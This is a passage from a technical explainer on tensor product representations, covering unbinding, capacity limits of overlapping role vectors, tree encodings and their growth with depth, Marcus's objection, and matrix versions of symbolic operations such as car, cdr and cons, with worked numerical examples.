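Zhang and McCoy used a compromise when they fitted TPRs to trained networks. Their role vectors were learned and only approximately right, so they computed unbinding vectors with a *regularized* pseudoinverse, (RᵀR + λI)⁻¹Rᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and λ was 0.1. The added term keeps the unbinding vectors short but allows some intrusion. In the running example, it would replace (1, −0.75) with about (0.87, −0.56). The length falls from 1.25 to 1.04, and unbinding the first letter returns about 0.87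 f_a + 0.07 f_b.

Zhang and McCoy met a harder version of this problem one step earlier. Their fitted TPRs include an extra matrix that allows for a change of coordinates, so unbinding has to start by undoing that matrix. For one network, the fitted TPR had 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and the network's state had only 256, so the matrix had no exact inverse. They also tried using 400 numbers for each, which should in principle make the matrix invertible. The inverse recovered the TPR from their formula's output but not from the network's actual states, even though the output and the states were closely correlated. The matrix shrank many directions almost to nothing, so its inverse enormously magnified small mismatches in those directions. A regularized inverse often worked well, with its strength chosen by testing it on batches of network states. They suggest that the TPRs may occupy only part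 of the available space, but they offer no principled explanation.

### Looking up a filler, and looking up several things at once

The outer product treats fillers and roles alike, so the same procedure can find a role from its filler. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, each has its own unbinding vector. The unbinding vector for a is v_a = (1/7, 3/7), whose inner product is 1 with f_a and 0 with f_b. Taking the inner product of v_a with each column of the grid for ab gives (1, 0), which is r_1.

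Each position holds only one letter, but a letter can occupy several positions. In the grid for aa, the same lookup returns r_1 + r_2 = (1.6, 0.8). If the role vectors are linearly independent, this sum identifies the positions, because its inner product with u_j is 1 if the letter is in position j and 0 if it isn't. The lookup returns zero if the letter is absent, so one linear operation can check every position for it.

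Unbinding a role that holds two fillers likewise returns their sum. Suppose a network adds the codes of the strings ab and cd. Unbinding the first position returns f_a + f_c, and unbinding the second returns f_b + f_d. If the filler vectors are independent, we can identify the two letters in each sum, but not which first letter goes with which second letter, because the codes of ad and cb add up to the same total. Smolensky points out that using the following letter as the role avoids this particular confusion, because a then fills "before b" and c fills "before d".

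Longer products allow lookups with several known items. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) encodes a fact such as "John is at the office at time 2" as the product of four vectors, for the relation, John, the office and the time, and adds up the products for all known facts. To find when John was at the office, a system unbinds with the vectors for the relation, John and the office. Each stored fact contributes its time vector multiplied by three inner products. With orthonormal vectors, all three equal 1 for a matching fact, and at least one is 0 for every other fact. If exactly one fact matches, the answer is exact, and if several match, the answer is the sum of their time vectors. The paper assumes orthonormal vectors only for convenience. If the vectors are linearly independent but not orthonormal, the system uses their unbinding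 vectors instead.

Exact unbinding also makes it possible to replace a filler without disturbing the rest. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, give the rule

new T = T + (f_new − T u_i) ⊗ r_i,

which subtracts whatever the role held and adds the new filler. To change ab into bb, T u_1 returns f_a, the difference f_b − f_a is (2, −3), and adding (2, −3) ⊗ r_1 gives the rows (4.8, 2.4) and (−1.6, −0.8), which is the grid for bb.

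### How a network can learn to unbind

The circuit that forms bindings can also undo them. When the binding units hold T and the role units hold the unbinding vector u_i, each filler unit sums the products of binding and role activity in its row, and the filler units take the values of f_i. A network with several sets of filler and role units can unbind several roles at once. The network also needs a source for the vectors u_i, and Smolensky's simplest suggestion is an extra unit for each role, whose outgoing connections set up that role's unbinding vector when the unit is active.

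The network can also compute u_i from r_i. Smolensky's method uses the Widrow–Hoff rule (or delta rule) to train a linear network to turn each role vector into a one-hot vector, so that r_1 produces (1, 0) and r_2 produces (0, 1). The trained weight matrix is the inverse of R, and its rows are the unbinding vectors. Sending r_i forward through the connections activates only output unit i. Sending that activity back through the same connections produces row i, which is u_i, on the input units. In the running example, the two passes together multiply r_i by the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125).

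If the weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and r_1 and r_2 are presented in turn, the first row is (1, 0) after the first presentation of r_1, (1, −0.48) after the second, and (1, −0.65) after the third. Each round multiplies the remaining error by the square of the cosine between the role vectors. At a cosine of 0.6 the factor is 0.36, so five rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its starting value. At a cosine of 0.99, this takes about 230 rounds. Unbinding is therefore slow to learn, as well as sensitive to noise, when the role vectors nearly coincide.

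### Conditions for exact recovery

- **One filler per role.** A role with several fillers returns their sum.
- **Independent role vectors.** The vectors of all the roles that may be occupied must be linearly independent, which takes at least as many dimensions as roles. If the decoder knows which roles are occupied, only those need to be independent.
- **The right query vector.** Unbinding has to use u_i, computed for a set of roles that includes every occupied one. The role vector r_i can replace it only if the role vectors are orthonormal, or orthogonal if the scale of the result doesn't matter.
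- **An undamaged grid.** Noise, missing units and nonlinear changes all alter the result, and the harm from noise grows with the length of u_i.
- **Distinct filler vectors.** Unbinding returns a vector. To name the symbol it stands for, each filler must have its own nonzero vector.

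## Recovering a filler when roles outnumber dimensions

Exact unbinding needs at least as many role dimensions as roles, which is impractical for deep trees and impossible for strings of unlimited length. The alternative is to let role vectors overlap and accept some error. The harm from this overlap depends largely on what information the decoder already has about the fillers.

### Three roles in a plane

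Three role vectors of length 1 can lie in a plane at 120° to one another: r_1 = (1, 0), r_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and r_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). They add up to zero, so the code for the string aaa, f_a ⊗ (r_1 + r_2 + r_3), is a matrix of zeros. The string bbb has the same all-zero code, so the encoding is not faithful.

Most other strings still have unique codes. With these role vectors, two strings get the same code only if their fillers differ by the same vector in all three positions, as those of aaa and bbb do. In a generic alphabet, where no two pairs of letters differ by the same vector, only strings of one repeated letter collide. With 26 letters, 26 of the 17,576 strings share the zero code, and the other 17,550 each have a different code. More strings collide if the alphabet is regularly spaced. If a, b and c were the numbers 1, 2 and 3, aab and bbc would collide, because each letter of bbc is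 one more than the matching letter of aab.

Self-addressing makes it clear what has gone missing. If f_1, f_2 and f_3 are the three fillers, then

T r_1 = f_1 − ½ f_2 − ½ f_3,

which is one and a half times the difference between the first filler and the average of all three. The grid contains each letter's difference from the average but no trace of the average itself. If the fillers could be any vectors, nothing could restore it. A decoder that knows the alphabet can work out which letters would produce the differences it finds, unless they are all zero.

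In general, such a decoder might have to compare the grid with the code of every possible string, which is infeasible for long strings. A practical decoder recovers the filler of one role at a time and tolerates some interference from the other roles.

### How much random role vectors overlap

Smolensky calculated the intrusion for strings of unlimited length when each position has a random role vector of length 1 in N dimensions. The intrusion of one role into another is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Ignoring its sign, its expected size is

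√(2 / (π(N − 1))).

This falls in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving the overlap takes about four times as many dimensions.

The overlap is small because, in high dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. On a globe, the circle of points at an angle θ from the north pole has a length proportional to sin θ, so it is longest at the equator. In N dimensions, the corresponding factor is (sin θ)^(N−2). For N = 101, this factor is only about 0.2% as large at 70° as at 90°. Smolensky's formula is the average absolute value of cos θ, weighted by this factor.

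Smolensky also gives a quick check, which adds one unit vector to N orthonormal role vectors. If the new vector is equally close to all of them, its inner product with each must be 1/√N.

With n bindings, the expected sizes of the intrusions into one role add up to n − 1 times the value in the formula. This total equals the weight of the correct filler when

n = √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1.

For N = 101, the expected overlap is 0.080 and the limit is about 13 bindings. For N = 1,001, the overlap falls to 0.025 and the limit rises to about 40, so multiplying the dimensions by ten only triples the number of bindings.

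Smolensky calls this estimate "very conservative" because it adds the intrusions as if they all pushed the recovered vector in the same direction. Some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If the fillers are orthonormal, the squared length of the error is the sum of n − 1 squared cosines. *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme* (Haley and Smolensky, 2020) proves that the squared cosine between two random role vectors averages 1/N. The error's length is therefore about √((n − 1)/N). With 41 bindings and N = 1,001, this is 0.2, whereas the conservative estimate is 1. The error becomes as long as the correct filler only at about 1,000 bindings, so by this measure capacity grows in proportion to N rather than to its square root.

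### Clean-up and graceful saturation

*Clean-up* replaces a noisy recovered vector with the nearest known filler vector. In the running example, self-addressing returned (2.8, 1.4) for the first letter of ab. This is 1.9 away from f_a = (1, 2) and 2.4 away from f_b = (3, −1), so clean-up returns a. For the second letter, self-addressing gives (3.6, 0.2), and clean-up returns b. Both letters are exactly right despite an intrusion of 0.6. If the cosine between the role vectors is 0.99, however, clean-up returns b both times, so the first letter is wrong. Clean-up either removes the error completely or returns the wrong letter. Schemes that keep bindings at a fixed vector size also depend on comparison with known vectors, as *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) explains.

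Repeated fillers are the main source of recovery errors. Suppose the fillers are orthonormal, each occurs once, and clean-up picks the one with the largest inner product. The correct filler scores 1, and each wrong filler scores at most the cosine between two different role vectors, which is below 1, so clean-up always picks the correct filler. But if a wrong filler occurs in several roles, its cosines add up and may exceed 1. Repetition can also cancel the correct filler. For aaa with the three role vectors at 120°, the score of a is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0.

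Haley and Smolensky analyse an unfavourable case in which one role holds a and k other roles all hold b. Clean-up mistakes the a for b when the k cosines add up to more than 1. For large k, they show that the probability of this is below

e^(−N/2k) / √(2πN/k).

The upper bound on the error is 0.09% with ten role dimensions per wrong binding, 2.7% with four, and 24% with one. The actual error in the simulations was substantially lower.

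Smolensky calls this gradual decline *graceful saturation*. The formal definition requires, first, that changing any one filler changes the code, however long the structure, and second, that the encoding stops being faithful beyond some length. Registers meet only the second condition, because an eighth letter has no effect on a network with seven slots. Random role vectors meet the first because every filler is multiplied by a nonzero vector. They meet the second if fillers can be any vectors, since more than N role vectors must be linearly dependent. With a fixed alphabet, two strings almost never get exactly the same code, but their codes become too close together to distinguish reliably.

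Random role vectors lack the similarity between neighbouring positions that helps a network generalize. Adding that similarity would make the recovered filler less accurate, because any similarity between role vectors also causes intrusion from other fillers.

### Sentences and parse trees

Haley and Smolensky tested self-addressing with clean-up, using cosine to find the nearest filler. They first used random role vectors of 25, 100 or 200 dimensions and random 100-dimensional filler vectors, with vocabularies of 2,000 to 50,000 fillers. Generally, fewer than 1% of the recovered fillers were wrong as long as there were fewer than two bindings per role dimension. Vocabulary size made little difference.

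With two bindings per role dimension, the error vector is about 1.4 times as long as the correct filler. Clean-up still works because the error is spread over 100 filler dimensions, so its component along any one wrong filler is typically only about 0.14 times the correct filler's length.

They then encoded 49,442 English sentences of up to 50 words from a Reuters news corpus. The fillers were 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec, a program that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts, and the decoder chose each word from about three million candidates. With 25-dimensional random role vectors, the limit for 1% error was again about two words per dimension, or about 50 words, the length of the longest sentences in the sample. One probe of an Othello-playing network uses 52 role dimensions for 64 squares, which is well within this limit.

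For these sentences, overlapping roles only halve the size of the grid that exact recovery requires. The possible reduction is far larger for trees. A parse tree may have only a hundred nodes, but they can occupy any of an enormous number of positions, and guaranteeing exact recovery requires a dimension for each possible position. Haley and Smolensky hypothesized that only the number of occupied positions matters.

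Storing a random vector for every possible position in a tree would be impossible, so each vector is computed when it is needed. The path between a node and the root is written as a string of bits. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way, turns these bits into a long pseudorandom sequence. This sequence is converted into N normally distributed numbers, and the resulting vector is scaled to length 1. A position always gets the same vector, and neighbouring positions get unrelated ones.

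The decoder must also determine which positions are occupied. The length of the recovered vector was an unreliable guide, so Haley and Smolensky used distinct filler vectors for nodes that are the last child of their parent and for nodes with no children. The decoder starts at the root and uses these markers to select the next position to check. They tested the method on 35,379 parse trees and counted both missing and spurious nodes as errors. With 200 role dimensions and 150 filler dimensions, or 30,000 numbers, the error stayed below 1% for trees of fewer than 150 nodes. The trees were up to 29 levels deep, with up to 98 branches at a node. Haley and Smolensky calculated that a code with independent vectors for every possible position in such trees would need about 8.6 × 10^57 numbers.

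That comparison overstates the saving for any single tree. With fewer than 150 nodes in 200 dimensions, the role vectors of the occupied positions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a decoder given those positions could recover every label exactly. Registers for 150 known positions would take only 22,500 numbers. The hashed code has the advantage that its decoder can find the positions as well as the labels.

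The need to find the occupied positions in a tree also limits the method. With at least 150 filler dimensions, it could handle between 0.69 and 1 nodes per role dimension, compared with about two words per role dimension for sentences. One wrong marker can make the decoder skip a whole subtree or read labels from empty positions. In a preliminary test, telling the decoder which nodes were last or childless raised the ratio to about two nodes per role dimension.

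### How many pairs a grid can hold

Research on how language models store facts has produced sharper results on how many pairs of vectors, such as the role-filler pairs of a TPR, one grid can store. These studies pair each of n random input vectors with its own random output vector, all of dimension d. Retrieval succeeds if the correct output has the largest inner product with the recovered vector, which is a form of clean-up. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a plain sum of outer products can store d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

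Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large d. A matrix that retrieves all n pairs almost certainly exists when d² is above 2n log n, and almost certainly doesn't when d² is below it. The plain sum is enough when d² is above 8n log n.

A rough argument explains the limit. The correct output scores about 1, while each wrong output has a random score of typical size √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size, so it reaches the correct output's score when d² = 2n log n. For d = 1,000, the formulas give about 46,000 pairs for the best matrix and 13,000 for the plain sum, although they become exact only as d grows without limit. Exact unbinding would work for at most 1,000 pairs.

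*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives the same limit from a simplified version of the problem and explains why the best matrix outperforms the plain sum. In the plain sum, the correct scores fluctuate widely, so some are higher than they need to be and others are too low. The best matrix puts each correct score just above the level of the strongest competitor. But finding this matrix requires all the pairs at once, as with Widrow–Hoff weights, and the result is no longer a TPR with a separate term for each binding.

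Above the limit, a matrix can still narrow the choice. A formula from Barnfield and colleagues implies that a matrix storing about d²/4 pairs can place nearly every correct output in the top 10% of candidates. This list is useful only if later processing can shorten it.

If fillers have d dimensions and roles have N, the same rough argument applies with d × N in place of d². Haley and Smolensky's limit of two random bindings per role dimension is therefore probably due to their 100-dimensional fillers, and longer filler vectors should raise it. However, these capacities assume that no two inputs share an output. When inputs do share outputs, capacity may be as low as d, according to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Letters and grammatical labels often repeat, and longer filler vectors don't help with this, because all the intrusions from a repeated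 filler lie along the same line. That may be why lengthening filler vectors beyond 150 dimensions improved results only slightly for parse trees.

### Optimizing the role vectors

Random role vectors are convenient but not always the best choice. Smolensky calls role vectors optimal if they let a linear network recover the fillers with the least error. One set of the network's connections, whose weights are the role vectors, encodes the fillers into the grid. A second set reads them all back out, with weights that minimize the mean squared difference between the recovered fillers and the originals.

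A network can learn such vectors by *recirculation*. Activity travels around a closed loop, and the strength of each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its start and the rate of change of activity at its end.

If the fillers in different roles vary independently and by the same amount, the smallest possible total error for n roles in N dimensions equals the variance of n − N fillers. Any role vectors that span all N dimensions achieve it. For three roles in a plane, this minimum is the variance of one filler. The role vectors at 120° spread this error evenly over the three fillers. Two registers, with a zero vector for the third role, lose the third filler and keep the other two. Both codes have the same total error, so graceful saturation spreads the loss without reducing it. If the fillers are correlated, the choice of role vectors does affect the total error,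 and the best ones preserve the combinations of fillers that vary most.

Self-addressing has no separately fitted decoder, so the angles between role vectors matter more. For n role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, the squared cosines between one role and all the others add up to at least n/N − 1 on average, compared with about n/N for random vectors. The three vectors at 120° achieve the minimum, ½. Compared with random vectors, the best spacing halves the average squared error when there are twice as many roles as dimensions, but reduces it by only a tenth when there are ten times as many.

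## Encoding trees and what nesting costs

The role-filler formula works for trees as well as strings if each position in the tree has its own role. Smolensky uses trees from Lisp, a programming language that builds its data from pairs. A pair (x.y) has a left part x and a right part y, and each part is either an *atom*, such as a single symbol, or another pair. Nested pairs form a binary tree whose leaves are the atoms, and only the atoms are fillers.

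### Naming a position by its path

The role of a leaf is the path between it and the root, with 0 for a left branch and 1 for a right branch. The expression (a.(b.c)) has a on its left and the pair (b.c) on its right, so its bindings are

a/r_0, b/r_01 and c/r_11.

In the tree for (a.(b.c)), the atom b has the role r_01, where 0 means left and 1 means right. Smolensky's digits run from the leaf up to the root, so the path from the root to b goes right and then left. This order comes from Lisp, where *car* takes the left part of a pair and *cdr* the right part. The *cadr* of an expression is the car of its cdr, which is b in this example. The role r_1 is empty because the right part of the whole expression is a pair, not an atom.

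This role scheme is faithful and has single-valued roles. An atom also cannot have anything below it, so if a fills r_0, then r_00 and r_10 must be empty. Adding the codes of two trees can break this rule. For example, the sum of the codes for the lists (a) and ((b)) has a at r_0 and b at r_00, which is not the code of any Lisp expression.

Other papers order the digits differently. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, read them from the root down, so their r_011 means left, right, right. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) gives the leaves "some", "sad" and "sheep" the roles r_00, r_100 and r_1100. These must also be read from the root down, because Smolensky's order would place "sad" below "some", which is a leaf. beim Graben and Gerth (2018), in *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars*, treat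 the first digit as the first step from the root when they look up a label, but as the last step when they extract a subtree.

### Recursive role vectors

Smolensky's 1990 article assumes that the role vectors for different paths are linearly independent but doesn't specify how to construct them. A *recursive role vector* is a product of the vectors for the steps in its path, so the vectors for "left" and "right" determine all the others. Let r_0 = (1, 0) stand for left and r_1 = (0.6, 0.8) for right.

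The products arise from encoding the tree from the inside out. The pair (b.c) has the code f_b ⊗ r_0 + f_c ⊗ r_1. To make it the right part of a larger pair, we treat this whole code as a filler and bind it to r_1. Adding a on the left gives

T = f_a ⊗ r_0 + f_b ⊗ r_0 ⊗ r_1 + f_c ⊗ r_1 ⊗ r_1.

The role vector r_01 is therefore r_0 ⊗ r_1, a grid with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Reversing the factors gives r_10, with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0), so the paths "right, then left" and "left, then right" have different role vectors.

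If the two step vectors are linearly independent, all their products at any given depth are too, so exact unbinding still works. Similar paths also have similar vectors. With these step vectors, the inner product of two paths of equal length is 0.6 raised to the number of steps at which they differ. It is 0.6 for r_01 and r_11, which differ in one step, and 0.36 for r_01 and r_10, which differ in two.

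This similarity makes deep leaves sensitive to noise. The unbinding vector of a path is the product of the unbinding vectors of its steps. Both step unbinding vectors have length 1.25 here, so the path's unbinding vector has length 1.25^10, about 9, at depth 10 and about 87 at depth 20. Errors in the code grow by the same factor. Orthonormal step vectors avoid the problem but make all positions at the same depth equally dissimilar.

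### Why each depth needs its own block

The *order* of a tensor, which Smolensky calls its rank, is the number of indices needed to pick out one entry. A vector has order one and a grid has order two. In the code for (a.(b.c)), the term for a has order two, while the terms for b and c have order three. If filler vectors have F dimensions, the term for a has 2F entries and the terms for b and c have 4F each, so we cannot add the term for a to the other two entry by entry.

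The usual solution is to give each depth its own block of numbers and place the blocks side by side. Terms of the same depth add up within their block, and a plus sign between terms of different depths means only that both blocks are present. Mathematicians call this a *direct sum*, and some papers call the resulting space a Fock space, after the spaces physicists use for systems with a varying number of particles.

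A third step vector meaning "no step" could pad every path to the same length, so separate blocks would be unnecessary. However, for trees up to depth D, this takes F × 3^D numbers. With F = 100 and D = 10, that is 5.9 million, compared with about 205,000 for separate blocks.

### How the code grows

A binary tree has one position at the root, two at depth 1, four at depth 2 and 2^d at depth d. With two-dimensional step vectors, the block for depth d has F × 2^d numbers. The whole code up to depth D therefore has

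F × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^D) = F(2^(D+1) − 1)

numbers. Each extra level roughly doubles the total. For 100-dimensional fillers, the sizes are:

| Maximum depth | Possible positions | Numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 700 |
| 5 | 63 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 204,700 |
| 16 | 131,071 | 13.1 million |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 210 million |
| 29 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion |

This growth also occurs without recursive role vectors. Soulos, Hu and colleagues give every possible node its own orthonormal role vector, and for binary trees their code is exactly the same size. If each node can have b children, their formula for the number of positions is (b^(D+1) − 1)/(b − 1), which gives 88,573 for three children and depth 10. Recursive role vectors do take less space to store. At depth 10, separate role vectors for a binary tree take 2,047 × 2,047 numbers, or about 4.2 million, while the two step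 vectors take four.

The size of the representation depends on how many positions are possible, however few a particular tree occupies. Smolensky points out that a string is a special case of a tree, with each element on the left and the rest of the string on the right. A 20-element list in this form is 20 levels deep and has only 21 leaves, including the end marker. A code that allows for any binary tree of that depth still takes 210 million numbers, because it has to leave room for all the other trees, whereas 20 positional roles would take 2,000. With no limit on depth, the space has infinitely many dimensions, as in the theorem on binary trees in Smolensky's 2012 article.

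### Marcus's objection, recomputed

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the brain is unlikely to store nested structures as tensor products, because the number of units needed grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. In his example, a filler takes ten on-off units, enough for 1,024 patterns, and a role takes three. Five levels of embedding would need (10 × 3)^5 = 24,300,000 units, which Marcus calls "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

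This calculation doesn't match the method that Marcus describes just before it. To encode [C [A B]], Marcus first encodes [A B] and then multiplies the result by the vector for "right subtree". Each further level therefore multiplies the size by three, for the role, and the ten filler units enter only once. The deepest of five levels needs 10 × 3^5 = 2,430 units, and all levels from the root down need

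10 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) = 3,640.

With two-unit roles the total would be 630. Marcus's formula would be right for a code that multiplied five complete bindings together, but a TPR adds its bindings. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) still cite the larger figure in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, where they say exact unbinding requires about 10^7 nodes for five levels.

The correction only delays the problem. With Marcus's ten-unit fillers and three-unit roles, the code reaches 24 million units at depth 13 instead of depth 5, and 52 billion at depth 20.

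### Ways around the growth

A program can leave out the empty positions. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) uses one-hot role vectors and stores each filler with an integer that identifies its position. The integer is Smolensky's path with a 1 in front, read in binary. In (a.(b.c)), the addresses of a, b and c are 10, 101 and 111, or 2, 5 and 7. A tree with 150 occupied nodes and 100-dimensional fillers then takes 15,150 numbers, whether it is 10 levels deep or 20. If every position is occupied, the sparse form is slightly larger than the full one because it also stores the addresses.

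An earlier network that used full codes could handle trees up to depth 10, but for datasets with trees up to depth 14 or 16, not even one example fitted into memory. The matrices the network stored for rearranging trees probably took up more of the memory than the codes did. A tree of depth 14 has 32,767 positions, so a full matrix that connects them to one another has over a billion entries, while the code for the tree has only about 2.1 million numbers with 64-dimensional fillers.

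As Soulos, Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, the one-hot roles used in sparse storage have no similarity to one another, so a network loses the generalization across positions that Smolensky wanted from distributed roles. Sparse storage also doesn't answer Marcus's objection about the brain, because a brain with a separate pool of neurons for each position has those neurons even when they are silent, whereas a program needn't allocate memory for an empty position.

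Overlapping role vectors, such as Haley and Smolensky's pseudorandom ones, also need fewer units, and other schemes shrink every binding back to a fixed size, but both make recovery inexact. If the number of units is fixed, accuracy declines gradually as structures become more complex, and Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata suggested in 1992 that human performance might decline in the same way. Marcus answers that nobody had shown that the two declines match. The suggestion needs that evidence, because almost any memory with limited capacity gets worse when overloaded.

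Limiting the depth of trees makes exact codes practical for Marcus's five levels, but not for the parse trees of long written sentences. The newspaper parse trees that Haley and Smolensky encoded had up to 29 levels. With 100-dimensional fillers, an exact code for all binary trees of that depth would need 107 billion numbers. People have great trouble with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which nests one clause inside another twice, but this doesn't show that the brain needs exact codes only for shallow trees. The difficulty concerns clauses that interrupt other clauses, and a tree can be deep without any of them. For example, "This is the dog that chased the cat that bit the rat" gets deeper with every clause and is easy to follow.

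### Relations with several arguments

Marcus's assumption that fillers multiply is closer to the truth for another use of tensor products. The statement loves(John, Mary) can have the code

loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary,

a third-order tensor with one number for every combination of an entry from each of the three vectors. Reversing the last two factors gives loves(Mary, John), which has a different code as long as neither person's vector is a multiple of the other's.

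A relation with n arguments needs a tensor of order n + 1, because the relation has its own vector. If all the vectors have F dimensions, the tensor has F^(n+1) numbers. With F = 100, sleeps(John) takes 10,000 numbers, loves(John, Mary) takes a million, and gives(John, Mary, book) takes 100 million. We could treat "loves Mary" as a role that John fills, as Smolensky does with "to the left of b". This doesn't reduce the size, because the vector for "loves Mary" is itself a product of two vectors.

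Tensors for relations grow faster with nesting than tensors for trees do. In knows(Bill, loves(John, Mary)), the inner statement is an argument, so the code is a product of five vectors and takes 10 billion numbers at F = 100. Each further level adds two more fillers to the product. Even with Marcus's ten-unit fillers, five levels of two-argument relations would need a tensor of order 11, with 10^11 units, so Marcus's figure of 24 million is too low for this kind of code.

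A cheaper code for loves(John, Mary) gives the relation and its two arguments a role each and adds three bindings:

loves ⊗ r_relation + John ⊗ r_lover + Mary ⊗ r_loved.

With three-dimensional roles this takes 300 numbers at F = 100, and each level of nesting only triples the size of the deepest block. But this smaller encoding can become ambiguous when several statements share one vector. If "hates" uses the same argument roles as "loves", you can't tell from the sum who loves whom and who hates whom, the confusion Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Third-order tensors avoid this confusion if the vectors for the relations and the people are linearly independent.

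## Carrying out symbolic operations on encoded structures

Unbinding looks up one filler, but a symbolic program also removes elements, moves them and builds new structures from old ones. In Smolensky's 1990 article, a vector operation *represents* a symbolic one if applying it to the vector encoding any structure gives the vector encoding the symbolic operation's result. Many common operations can be represented by multiplication by a fixed matrix.

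### Adding and removing the first element of a string

A *stack* is a list that a program changes only at the front. *Pop* removes the first element, turning abc into bc, and *push* adds a new one. After a pop, each remaining letter moves forward one position. The vector operation for pop must therefore map r_1 to the zero vector, r_2 to r_1, r_3 to r_2, and so on.

Theorem 3.9 in Smolensky's article states that pop is linear and push is *affine* (a linear operation plus a constant) if the role vectors are linearly independent. Pop multiplies the grid T on the right by

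M = Σ_i u_i ⊗ r_(i−1),

where the sum starts at the second position. Each term unbinds one letter and binds it again one position earlier.

For the string ab, only one term matters. With u_2 = (0, 1.25) and r_1 = (1, 0), M has rows (0, 0) and (1.25, 0). Multiplying the grid with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (1.4, −0.8) by M gives rows (3, 0) and (−1, 0). This is f_b ⊗ r_1, the code for the string b.

To push a back on, the network moves b to the second position with the matrix u_1 ⊗ r_2, which has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.45, −0.6), then adds f_a ⊗ r_1 to restore the original grid. The added constant is necessary because the empty string is encoded as zero, and a linear operation maps zero to zero. With only two positions, pushing a third letter would lose the letter in the second position. Smolensky's proof avoids this by allowing unlimited positions.

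The matrices contain only role vectors and unbinding vectors. They work for any letters, including letters that the designer added after building the network.

### Taking a tree apart and rebuilding it

The corresponding operations on trees are Lisp's car, cdr and *cons*, which joins two expressions into a pair. From here on, r_0 and r_1 again stand for left and right steps in a tree, and u_0 and u_1 are their unbinding vectors.

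The path of b is 01 in (a.(b.c)) and 0 in the right part, (b.c). Cdr therefore deletes the final 1 from every path that ends in 1 and sets all other bindings to zero. Car does the same for paths that end in 0. Both operations are linear (Smolensky's Theorem 3.12). Given two codes, cons produces the code that has nothing at the root, the first code as its car and the second as its cdr. Exactly one such code exists for any two codes (Theorem 3.13).

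The vector operations for car and cdr turn every atom into zero, including the empty list, nil. Many versions of Lisp instead define the car and cdr of nil as nil. A linear operation can make an exception for nil if its vector is linearly independent of the vectors for all other atoms, but the operation then depends on the filler as well as the role.

Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, wrote these operations as matrices for recursive role vectors. The last factor in such a vector is the step nearest the root, so car unbinds that factor with u_0 and cdr unbinds it with u_1. Cons binds the code p of the left part and the code q of the right part to the two step vectors:

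cons(p, q) = p ⊗ r_0 + q ⊗ r_1 = W_cons0 p + W_cons1 q.

The pair (a.b) makes a small example. With r_0 = (1, 0) and r_1 = (0.6, 0.8), its code is the same grid as for the string ab. Written as a list, row by row, the grid is (2.8, 2.4, 1.4, −0.8). The matrices for this one level of the tree are:

| Matrix | Rows |
|---|---|
| W_car | (1, −0.75, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −0.75) |
| W_cdr | (0, 1.25, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1.25) |
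| W_cons0 | (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| W_cons1 | (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0), (0, 0.6), (0, 0.8) |

W_car turns the list into (1, 2), which is a, and W_cdr turns it into (3, −1), which is b. W_cons0 then turns b into (3, 0, −1, 0), and W_cons1 turns a into (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). Adding these two vectors gives (3.6, 0.8, 0.2, 1.6), the code for the reversed pair (b.a).

A network doesn't have to perform these steps one after another. Multiplying and adding the matrices in advance gives

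W_swap = W_cons0 W_cdr + W_cons1 W_car,

which turns (a.b) into (b.a) directly. Its effect is to multiply each row of the grid by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which exchanges r_0 and r_1. Applied to the last factor of a deeper tree's code, the same small matrix exchanges the two whole subtrees.

### From a passive sentence to its meaning in one step

Legendre and colleagues used this method to turn the parse tree of a sentence into a logical expression for its meaning. An active sentence has the tree (A.(V.P)), where A is the agent, V the verb and P the patient, the person or thing acted on. A passive sentence has the tree

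(P.((Aux.V).(by.A))),

where Aux is an auxiliary verb such as "are". Both should become (V.(A.P)), which stands for V(A, P). One of their examples is "All connectionists are feared by Minsky", whose meaning is feared(Minsky, all connectionists).

In the passive tree, the path to the verb starts at the root and goes right, left and right. The agent is three steps to the right, and the patient is one step to the left. The matrix for the whole rearrangement is

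W_p = W_cons0 W_cdr W_car W_cdr + W_cons1 (W_cons0 W_cdr W_cdr W_cdr + W_cons1 W_car).

The rightmost matrix in each product acts first. The first term extracts the verb and puts it on the left of the new tree. The terms in brackets extract the agent and the patient and join them into a pair, which W_cons1 puts on the right.

The network used W_p as the connection weights between its input and output units, so the whole rearrangement took one pass. It represented seven atoms with vectors of three numbers and used two orthonormal step vectors. Trees could be up to depth 4, which gives 31 positions, so a code had 3 × 31 = 93 numbers. The seven atom vectors were linearly dependent, but this does not prevent exact unbinding.

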